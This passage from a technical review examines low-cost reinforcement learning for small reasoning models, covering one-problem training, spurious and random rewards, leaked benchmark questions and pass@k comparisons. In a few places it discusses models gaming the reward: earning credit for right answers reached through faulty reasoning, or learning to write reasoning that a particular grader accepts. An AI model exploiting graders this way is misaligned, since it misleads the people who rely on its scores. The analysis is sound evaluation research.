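Wang, Asilis and colleagues suggest that LoRA works so quickly here because the model mostly learns the rewarded format of reasoning and keeps its existing knowledge. One of their experiments supports this fairly well. When they removed the reward for correct answers and kept only the rewards for layout, length and similar features, the best checkpoint averaged 50.6% on six benchmarks after 850 steps, compared with 49.5% after 500 steps with the correctness reward included. The correctness reward apparently sped up training but did not raise the best score.

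Training for longer didn't help either. On DeepScaleR's data, the six-benchmark average peaked at 48.4% after 1,000 steps and had sunk to 34.5% by step 2,500, well below the 41.2% of the untrained model. Part of the reason Tina was cheap is that the useful phase ended early. (Later work has cut the number of trained weights much further, down to 13.)

### VibeThinker: distillation first, then reinforcement learning

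VibeThinker-1.5B used about as many GPU-hours as DeepScaleR but scored 74.4% on AIME 2025, against DeepScaleR's 31.5%. That is level with MiniMax-M1, a 456-billion-weight model whose post-training cost $535,000. But VibeThinker's training starts with a supervised stage, in which the model learns a wide range of solution methods from examples, and reinforcement learning then strengthens the ones that work. The stated $7,800 covers only 3,900 GPU-hours at $2 each and excludes the cost of any teacher model.

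Its successor, *VibeThinker-3B*, has the most striking score of 2026 among models this small. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a coding model of 3 billion weights that had only been pretrained. They had strong teacher models write several solutions to each problem, discarded the faulty ones, and trained the student on the rest for five passes, then on the hardest examples for two more. They then applied reinforcement learning, first in mathematics, then code, then science. They used the model's best attempts from those stages for another round of supervised training.

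The model scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, averaged over 64 attempts at each question, so luck plays little part. DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion weights, scores 94.2%. In LeetCode programming contests held in April and May 2026, too recently to be in the pretraining data of the model's starting point, 123 of its 128 first submissions passed. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, however, it scored 70.2%, compared with 91.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Xu and colleagues infer that reasoning can be compressed into fewer weights than broad knowledge can.

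A small model can still be expensive to train. Each attempt in the reinforcement learning stages could run to 64,000 tokens, and the teachers had to generate a large body of text beforehand. The 94.3% reflects the whole sequence of stages, so it doesn't show the gain from reinforcement learning alone.

### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model that had only been pretrained, on a single problem. In the example they studied most, the task is to find the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, but the answer key gives 12.8. Before this training, the model usually got the method right and wrote 12.7, but in 6% of 128 attempts it wrote 12.8, which would have earned the reward.

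Each training step used 128 copies of the problem with eight attempts at each, or 1,024 attempts in all. Within 100 steps the model gave the expected answer almost every time. Scores on other problems kept rising after that, even though nearly all groups of eight attempts gave no training signal and learning should have stopped. With a second problem, from geometry, the average score over six mathematics benchmarks rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

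A term in the training objective that rewards varied output, known as the entropy loss, kept the training signal from disappearing. It encourages the model to try new phrasings and methods, which occasionally fail. If accuracy is 99%, about 8% of groups of eight contain a failure, or roughly ten of the 128 groups in each step. In a group with seven successes and one failure, the failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each success only +0.38, so a rare mistake has a large effect on the weights. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the solved problem acts as a guard, because the model can explore freely while training penalizes any exploration that breaks an answer it already knew. Removing the entropy loss did end most of the improvement after about step 150.

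The model eventually overfitted. After about 1,400 steps, its reasoning on the sail problem became multilingual gibberish surrounding a correct calculation, but its answers to test problems were still readable and accurate.

Training on a single problem raised scores in every branch of mathematics in MATH500 and didn't especially favour the problem's own branch. The gains were much less even across models. Averaged over the six benchmarks, training on the sail problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 22.4% to 40.2%, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct only from 17.5% to 19.0%. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B rose from 37.4% to 44.3%, compared with 49.1% after training on 1,209 problems. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 1.5 points.

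That pattern raises the suspicion that the training mostly taught an untidy model to finish its answers. Wang and colleagues ran several controls on this, all starting from the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

| Treatment | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| 1,209 problems, reward for the right answer | 73.6 | 35.9 |
| Sail problem, reward for the right answer | 72.8 | 35.0 |
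| Sail problem, reward for any readable final answer | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| Only the cube-root step, reward for the right answer | 65.4 | 30.0 |
| Entropy loss alone, no reward, 20 steps | 63.4 | 25.0 |
| Sail problem and a solution shown in the prompt, no training | 59.0 | 25.5 |

Rewarding the model for any answer that the checker could read, right or wrong, produced 29 of the 37 points gained on MATH500 and two thirds of the gain in the average. The untrained model fell into repetition in about 40% of its MATH500 responses, which can leave no final answer at all, and stopping the repetition raises the score sharply. Unmarked final answers explained little of its low score, since a second grader that ignored the marking gave it almost the same score.

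Neither the format reward nor the prompt accounts for the remaining 5.8 points on the average. Training on the full sail problem also helped more than training on its hardest step alone, which suggests that practice at a chain of reasoning has some value. For the larger 7-billion-weight model, however, showing the problem and a solution in the prompt raised the average to 37.4% without any training, within three points of the reinforcement learning result.

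Changing the training answer mattered less than one might expect. Correcting it from 12.8 to 12.7 made little difference. Changing it to 4, which the model could learn to give, brought the MATH500 score to only 57.0%, while an answer the model could never guess gave 64.4%, about what the entropy loss achieves by itself. Other experiments went further and used random rewards.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability was already in the base model, because one problem contains almost no knowledge. The argument is good for Qwen2.5-Math, but "one example" refers only to the training data. The model made about two million attempts over 2,000 steps, and Wang and colleagues say the method saves no computing and may need more.

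### Why checkable tasks are cheap, and where the GPU time goes

In that experiment, two million attempts were graded against a single number, 12.8. Each check takes a tiny fraction of the time the model spends on the attempt. Using a human or a second large model as the grader would add to the cost of every attempt.

Most of the work is generating the attempts and learning from them. Each step has 1,024 attempts of up to 3,072 tokens, which can total a little over 3 million tokens per step and as many as 6 billion over the whole run. Generation is slow because the model produces one token at a time and has to read its weights from memory for each. The update afterwards can process all the tokens of an attempt together. Larger set-ups often dedicate at least one GPU to generation. To save on hardware, Tina used the same two GPUs for both jobs, and a typical step finished within a minute.

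The obvious way to make training cheaper is to limit the length of the model's attempts. Tina capped them at about 3,600 tokens, and the first VibeThinker began with a tight limit and relaxed it as training went on. With VibeThinker-3B, a tight limit early in training damaged the model's ability to reason at length, and raising the limit later didn't fully repair it. Xu and colleagues suspect that the limit had mostly cut unnecessary text from the weaker model's attempts, while the stronger model was using the extra length to reason. If they are right, this method saves less as the starting model improves.

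Testing is a cost too. It took $288 of Tina's $798.

### When the model almost never succeeds

All these runs depended on a starting model that was sometimes right. Even R1-Zero began at 15.6% on AIME. Problems that the current model always failed or always solved gave no training signal, so Xu and colleagues removed them and gave most weight to those it solved about half the time. In the single-problem experiments, training on a probability question that the model could hardly ever answer raised its MATH500 score by only 9 points. The entropy loss can produce such gains on its own, so the question itself may have contributed nothing.

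A model that starts with a low score can still improve substantially. Training on 1,209 problems raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MATH500 from 3.2% to 57.2% under the same test conditions. The model can hardly have learned that much mathematics from so little feedback, and many of its early failures were probably failures to answer properly. Verma therefore advises anyone whose rewards are stuck at zero to check first whether the program is reading the answers correctly.

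When the task really is out of reach, the book recommends fine-tuning on examples first or giving partial credit. Fine-tuning supplies the first successes but requires a source of examples. Partial credit restores differences in reward within a group of attempts, since one failed attempt can now score higher than another, but the model can then optimize for partial credit instead of the goal. Neither remedy is certain to work. Verma tried to train a 14-billion-weight model to fix bugs in whole software repositories. The first run collapsed, and in later runs training was stable but the model learned nothing. Verma then switched to distillation from a stronger teacher model.

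### Outside mathematics and code

There is much less evidence outside mathematics, and some of it comes from models trained only on mathematics. After training on the one geometry problem, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 48.0% to 55.8% on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions, and from 30.2% to 33.4% on the harder part. Training it on 1,209 mathematics problems instead lowered its score on the easier part to 42.2%. Tina's best checkpoint gained 4.5 points on GPQA Diamond, or nine questions, but other checkpoints from the same run scored between 30% and 41%.

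Quantum computing offers a more direct test because a simulator can check the answers. Ip and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to predict the measurement results of circuits with up to five qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and up to 50 operations. Supervised training on step-by-step simulations made it nearly perfect on circuits like those in its training data. It also handled longer sequences of operations, but it failed completely on circuits with more qubits. Adding GRPO lost some accuracy on familiar circuits but brought partial success on the larger ones. Both versions clearly outperformed GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model about 15 times the size.

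The traces for larger circuits are a reason for some caution about the partial success. Simulating $n$ qubits means keeping track of $2^n$ numbers, so a sixth qubit doubles the list from 32 to 64. Ip and colleagues found that both versions set up a list of the wrong length in these traces. The version trained with GRPO corrected the length only at the end, when it wrote its answers.

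## Control experiments: wrong rewards, leaked questions and other base models

A model's score can rise after training for several reasons. The model may have learned some mathematics or only stopped rambling. It may have seen the test questions in pretraining and needed little further training to recall the answers. The testers may have given the starting model an unsuitable prompt, or the trained model may have been lucky on a 30-question exam. Control experiments separate these causes by changing one thing, such as the reward, the questions or the starting model, and keeping the rest of the run the same.

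### Rewards that ignore the right answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling 16 attempts at each problem, and varied the reward rule. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| What earns the reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
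| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 | – |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | +26.0 | – |
| A specific wrong answer | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

For the wrong-answer run, Shao and colleagues kept only the problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. They suggest this might help because many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so the rewarded reasoning may be mostly sound, and because the model has to finish with a readable answer to get any reward. Neither reason applies when rewards are random. Changing the odds of a random reward from 50% to 70%, 30% or 0.1% affected how fast the model improved, but all these runs eventually gained 15 to 20 points.

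By contrast, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data of every model in the study. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The team then tried the same rewards on eight more models. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the coin-toss one. OLMo2 models, which the Allen Institute for AI trains on openly published data, improved significantly only with correct rewards. Uninformative rewards rarely helped Llama models and sometimes made them worse. Training on a single problem also improved most non-Qwen models little or not at all.

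Many papers proposing new kinds of reward tested them mainly on Qwen models, where almost any reward seems to work. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing rewards on several model families and routinely including a spurious reward as a control.

### How a coin toss can train a model

GRPO scores each attempt against its group's average, so if most of the attempts rewarded at random are correct, most of the penalised ones are too. So the gains from random rewards can't come simply from rewarding mostly correct attempts.

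Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a part of GRPO called clipping. The algorithm makes several updates from each batch of attempts, and clipping keeps the model from moving too far on one batch. Let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and $A$ the advantage of the attempt containing it. The token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

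where the clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2 in these runs. With random rewards, the advantages average zero, so between the two limits the upward and downward pushes cancel out. Once $\rho$ exceeds 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones. Below 0.8, it does the opposite.

This correction is lopsided for likely tokens. Clipping can only push up a token with a probability of 0.85, because the probability would have to reach an impossible 1.02 before clipping pushed it down. But a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. Over many updates, the model therefore does more of what it already tended to do.

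When Shao and colleagues prevented clipping, the coin-toss reward no longer gave a reliable gain. Some runs without clipping still improved, depending on the random seed (the number that fixes a run's chance events), and two of the three ways of preventing clipping also changed the batch sizes. They therefore left the exact mechanism open in the first version of the paper, but in the abstract of the February 2026 revision they present clipping as the explanation.

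Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a toy problem with two actions that have the same average reward. GRPO favoured whichever action the starting model had preferred, while REINFORCE, an older algorithm, behaved as expected. The bias therefore doesn't depend on language or mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) refines this account, finding that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change the model's entropy, or how varied its output is. Low entropy can also lock a model into a poor solution, so random rewards are no substitute for informative ones.

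### A coding habit or remembered answers

Clipping explains how noise can strengthen existing behaviour, but not why this leads to more correct answers. Shao and colleagues point to a behaviour they call code reasoning. In 65% of its MATH500 answers, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and predicted its output, although it could not run code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers containing code to over 90%.

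An experiment without any training supports this explanation. When the team made the model start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also did better without code. Under the rewards that changed its approach, 94% of its average gain came from problems where it switched from code to prose.

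Code reasoning is only part of the explanation. When the team withheld rewards from attempts containing Python, the reward for a boxed answer no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH500, and correct rewards also kept working. In the original runs, correct rewards first increased the use of code and then reduced it as the model got better at solving problems in prose, so they probably did more than reinforce the use of code.

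Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer a different explanation: the Qwen models had seen the test questions during pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each question's text and counted how often the model wrote the remaining 40% word for word. These are the percentages:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
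| AMC (US school competition) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and correctly answered 7. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the MATH500 questions correctly after seeing 60% of their text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. These results are hard to explain unless the questions had leaked, especially since the ability disappears on newer tests.

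To test whether spurious rewards help on unseen problems, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of 5 steps and, separately, 700 of 10 steps. Because the answers often have long decimals, the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. With this reward, the model improved steadily and passed the untrained model's best reward from 16 attempts. Random and wrong-answer rewards gave small, unstable gains at most, and rewarding only incorrect answers quickly destroyed performance.

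Wu and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards mainly help Qwen retrieve memorised answers. The evidence that questions leaked is much stronger than the evidence that recall produced the whole gain. Long arithmetic problems are fresh, but they also leave less choice of method than competition mathematics. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in benchmark questions change, which remembered answers can't explain. But it stops using code when the story around the problem is rewritten, so its choice of method may depend on familiar wording.

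The coding and memorization explanations could both be true. When Qwen completed truncated questions from memory, some of its solutions contained Python code, so it may have seen the benchmark problems in pretraining alongside solutions in code. The coding habit and the remembered answers would then have the same source.

Two later studies address the dispute but don't settle it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* uses training problems from datasets that aren't among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, but this doesn't rule out leaked test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies particular layers of the network as the source of the switch to memorised answers. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Questions that the model newly solved by switching to code would also meet that definition, so the results can't be used to distinguish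 memorisation from the switch to code.

### Reasoning habits before reinforcement learning

Leaked questions can't explain why models also differ on freshly generated puzzles. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, using the software from TinyZero and Countdown puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with $(30-25+3)\times 4$. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B in the same way for 250 steps with PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

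The team looked for four habits in the models' attempts: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama, and it checked and backtracked more as it improved. Even Llama-3.1-70B, a far larger model, rarely backtracked.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown traces in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet demonstrated them. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's score. When the traces showed all four habits, reinforcement learning made the useful ones, checking and backtracking, more common, while the other two faded.

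Two controls strengthen the result. Traces with empty reasoning, or with filler of the same length, left Llama at about 30 to 35%, so extra length alone didn't help. Traces that all ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, so Llama didn't need to copy correct solutions. But a failed Countdown attempt can still contain plenty of correct arithmetic and sensible search.

Because Claude's traces came from the same game, the team also gave Llama extra pretraining on a broader source, 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web pages rich in the four habits, which a larger Qwen model rewrote as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama again matched Qwen after reinforcement learning, while a control set of the same size with few of the habits helped little. The team told the rewriting model to include the habits in the first set, so part of the benefit may have come from that model's own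 reasoning style. Both results were only for Countdown.

A base model can respond poorly to reinforcement learning because it lacks certain habits, which a small amount of supervised training can supply. Llama acquired the habits this way, and reinforcement learning then strengthened them.

### Starting scores that are too low

Poor testing of the starting model can also create an apparent gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and the work on training with one example. They found that the starting scores in most of these papers were well below those in Qwen's official releases or in standardised tests. In quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the properly tested starting model.

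They list several likely causes:

- The prompt may not suit the model, or the grading program may fail to read its answers.
- The sampling temperature may differ from the recommended one.
- A limit on answer length may cut off attempts before the model gives its answer.
- The model may not know what format to use because the prompt contains no solved examples (including them is called few-shot prompting).

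Either training or a better test can fix all of these problems. Chandak and colleagues compared published scores without rerunning every experiment, and some of Qwen's official scores used few-shot prompts while the papers' scores did not. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, but argue that a method that is said to improve reasoning should at least beat a change to the prompt, which requires no training.

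Qwen's pretrained-only models are unusually sensitive to prompts. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, substantially lowers these models' scores. Training's apparent gains on MATH500 mostly brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its score without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to *Spurious Rewards*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, only 2 points less than the gain from 300 steps of training with coin-toss rewards.

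Scores also vary with the random seed. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 20 seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in first-attempt scores, with the largest variation on small tests such as AIME 2024. A difference of that size between two single runs may be due to chance, as the retests of Tina and Open-RS3 showed.

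### Which cheap gains survive

Gains by Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH500 are poor evidence of new mathematical ability. Rewards assigned by coin toss, an irrelevant prompt and an opening sentence about Python each produced at least half the gain from correct rewards. Correct rewards added about 8 points more than random ones, and they also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025 and on new arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning with correct answers therefore has an effect of its own, but it is much smaller than the total gain on MATH500.

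The gain Tina kept after retesting may have little to do with the correctness reward, which the model could do without. Leaked questions are less of a concern for TinyZero's result, because new puzzles can be generated for each test. But the result still depended on a starting model that already tended to check its work and backtrack.

The s1 and LIMO results are harder to judge because both projects relied heavily on MATH500 and AIME 2024, which had leaked into the pretraining of smaller models in the same Qwen2.5 family. Some of the gains could be recall, so their exact size is uncertain, but recall is unlikely to explain all of them. LIMO also improved on science questions, and the NuminaMath training lowered the same model's scores, so mathematical training alone was not enough to bring out remembered answers.

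The improvements on newer exams are the most credible. The OpenThoughts model improved greatly on AIME 2025, whose questions the audited Qwen2.5 models could not complete from memory, and VibeThinker-3B did very well on AIME 2026. A better prompt or a lucky seed is very unlikely to explain either result. But both projects used far more training than the smallest runs.

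## Repeated-sampling tests: can the base model already solve the problem?

Training with correct rewards produces gains that random rewards and better prompts don't. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, can help show whether this training lets the model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

Yue and colleagues published an influential comparison of base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning (RL). For mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights against versions that another team had trained with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. They also included two stronger RL-trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to AIME 2024. The researchers also compared similar pairs of models on programming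 and on mathematics with diagrams.

Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without solved examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens at a temperature of 0.6. The team sampled 128 attempts per problem on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the small competition sets.

### The curves cross

With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models scored higher than their base models. But the base models' scores rose faster as the number of attempts, $k$, grew, and they overtook the trained models at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which contains many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO scored nearly 30 points above their base models at $k=1$ but lost that lead as $k$ grew. The pattern was the same on programming and diagram problems.

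Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. The scores are percentages:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
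| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement on new problems and lowered pass@256 on them by less than a point. The next 300 steps mainly improved the score on the training problems, while pass@256 on new ones fell by another 4.4 points, which looks like ordinary overfitting. Three of the six RL algorithms tested ended level with the base model or slightly above it at $k=256$ on the new problems. So the evidence that training failed to widen the range of problems the model can solve is stronger than the evidence that training necessarily narrows it. The best pass@1 that any algorithm reached on new problems was still about 41 points below the base model's pass@256, so none came close to making the model solve in one attempt what the base model could solve in 256.

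Results for individual problems are similar. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In published results for 51 consecutive programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve.

A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, they found at least one solution with sound reasoning throughout for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, after setting aside one ambiguous case, they found sound reasoning for 5 of the base model's 6 problems and 4 of the trained model's 6.

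Another test used perplexity to check whether the base model would plausibly have written the trained model's solutions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty, and 2 means that its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions, so they were the kind of text it tends to write.

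That test covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model, and it relies on perplexity, which averages over all the tokens in a solution. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000. The base model would almost never produce that token, yet the token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by less than 1%.

Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on traces from R1, and its pass@$k$ stayed well above the base model's at every $k$ Yue and colleagues tried. A teacher's traces can contain steps the student would never have sampled.

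In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, by training the same Qwen model on the same dataset with each. With 256 attempts per problem, supervised fine-tuning kept or increased the number of problems the model could solve on all six benchmarks. DAPO reduced it on four and increased it on the two AIME exams. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher than supervised fine-tuning with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%) but much lower with 256 (55.2% to 66.9%).

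### Reinforcement learning needs a success to start from

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model samples. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. A group of 16 attempts contains a success with probability

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{16} \approx 0.16\%,$$

or about one group in 625. The remaining groups contain only failures, which give GRPO no signal. A run that returns to the problem ten times still has only a 1.6% chance of seeing a success.

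Programs that learned Go or Atari games by reinforcement learning started from scratch and kept improving without an obvious ceiling. Yue and colleagues suggest two reasons why language models differ. First, there are so many possible texts that a model starting from scratch would almost never find a rewarded one, so training has to start from a pretrained model, which is already likely to produce sensible attempts. Second, starting from a pretrained model limits the search, because attempts very different from its typical output are usually nonsense and earn no reward.

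This explains why training might not extend a model's reach. Training might also reduce that reach, because all problems share the same weights. When training makes one approach more likely, other approaches become less likely, including rare ones that solved some other problem. Training also makes the model's output less varied, but that doesn't fully explain the loss. When the team raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large $k$. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped a little, but the base model still did better at large $k$.

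Because problems share the same weights, practice on some could also help the model solve others it hasn't yet solved. Three lines of work claim to have found gains on problems the base model can't solve.

### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the correct one within 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. A high pass@k on AIME may therefore be weak evidence of mathematical ability.

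Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, based their objection to Yue and colleagues on this point. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version, and counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought", another name for a reasoning trace. In one of their examples, the base model assumed that a rhombus was a square, misplaced its centre, and still got the right answer, 480.

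When only the answers were scored, the base model caught up with the trained model, as before. When the reasoning was scored too, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which was released too late to be in Qwen2.5's training data. The two models differed little on MATH500 and AMC at large $k$, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to DAPO's training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

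Yue and colleagues found sound solutions in 5 of 6 cases on AIME 2024, which seems to contradict this. But they had first removed the problems that looked easy to guess, leaving 18 of the 30. Wen and colleagues kept the easy-to-guess problems, where lucky guesses help the base model most. The two teams also tested models of different sizes.

One weakness of the new measure is that another model grades the solutions. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B judged each solution three times, and Wen and colleagues report results under strict, lenient and majority rules. They also read many of the disputed cases themselves. But the judge's instructions list missing steps among the errors to look for, so a base model that reasons correctly but tersely could fail where a model that has learned to write everything out would pass. Wen and colleagues concede that their result could also mean that the trained model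 has learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no mistakes.

Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding correct answers favours sound reasoning, provided that sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning. Suppose 20% of attempts use sound reasoning, and that these reach the correct answer 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the rest. The mean reward is then 0.26 and its standard deviation about 0.44. In a large group, the average advantage is $(0.90-0.26)/0.44 \approx +1.46$ for a sound attempt and $(0.10-0.26)/0.44 \approx -0.36$ for an unsound one. The update therefore raises the share of sound reasoning, even though only the answers are graded.

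The proof doesn't remove the sampling limit, because training can't make sound reasoning more common if none of the model's attempts contain it. It also doesn't guarantee that training will eliminate flawed reasoning. After 400 steps of the team's own DAPO run, the model answered most training questions correctly almost every time, yet at the median only about 70% of its correct answers to such a question rested on sound reasoning. Because almost every attempt at these questions earned the reward, training didn't penalize the attempts that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

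Guessing matters much less in programming, where code has to pass a set of tests. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, an RL-trained version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had clearly higher pass@k than its starting model on most of six editions of the LiveCodeBench programming test. Skywork-OR1, trained from the same model, also stayed ahead of it up to 1,024 attempts, with the lead coming entirely from medium and hard problems. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with two other programming models, so the training recipe appears to matter.

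In mathematics, Skywork's version showed no such lead over the distilled model at large $k$, even when the reasoning was scored. The evidence that training extends the range of mathematics problems a model can solve therefore depends on one pair of models and a machine judge. The evidence in competitive programming is stronger.

### Longer training

According to Wen and colleagues, the 2025 project ProRL suggested a different reason for the crossing curves, that earlier runs had stayed within one domain and stopped before real exploration began. ProRL reported new reasoning patterns after longer training but acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

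ProRL started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the distilled model that Tina also used, and added several safeguards to GRPO so that a long run would keep exploring. It penalized the model for drifting from a reference copy, which it replaced from time to time so that the penalty wouldn't permanently keep the model near its starting point. It also set separate upper and lower clipping limits and used DAPO's method of replacing groups that give no training signal.

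Wu, Xuan and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, examined the result question by question. For each question, they recorded whether the starting model and the trained model produced at least one correct answer within the same budget, which was 4,096 or 8,192 attempts in mathematics and between 1,024 and 16,384 elsewhere. ProRL's second version behaved as follows:

| Questions solved at least once | Mathematics | Other subjects |
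|---|---|---|
| By both models | 1,349 | 1,039 |
| Only after training | 9 | 39 |
| Only before training | 62 | 113 |
| By neither | 127 | 666 |

After training, the model solved 48 questions that the base model had not, but failed 175 that the base model had solved. Some of these changes are luck, since a model that solves a question about once in 4,096 attempts may or may not solve it in a given test. If luck were the only cause, though, gains and losses should be roughly equal.

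The effect of training varied across three puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of the questions in one attempt, against 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model was ahead, at 40% to ProRL's 30%. On colouring graphs with 20 vertices, the first version of ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested, as it did on a planning puzzle and on one that asks for the rule behind rows of numbers.

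The AIME 2024 result is weaker evidence than it may seem. With 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved 28 of the 30 questions and ProRL's first version solved 25. Blind guessing would find nearly every answer in that many attempts, so the starting model may have solved more only because its answers were more scattered. The losses in the other subjects are harder to dismiss, although a model can also guess the answers on some of those tests.

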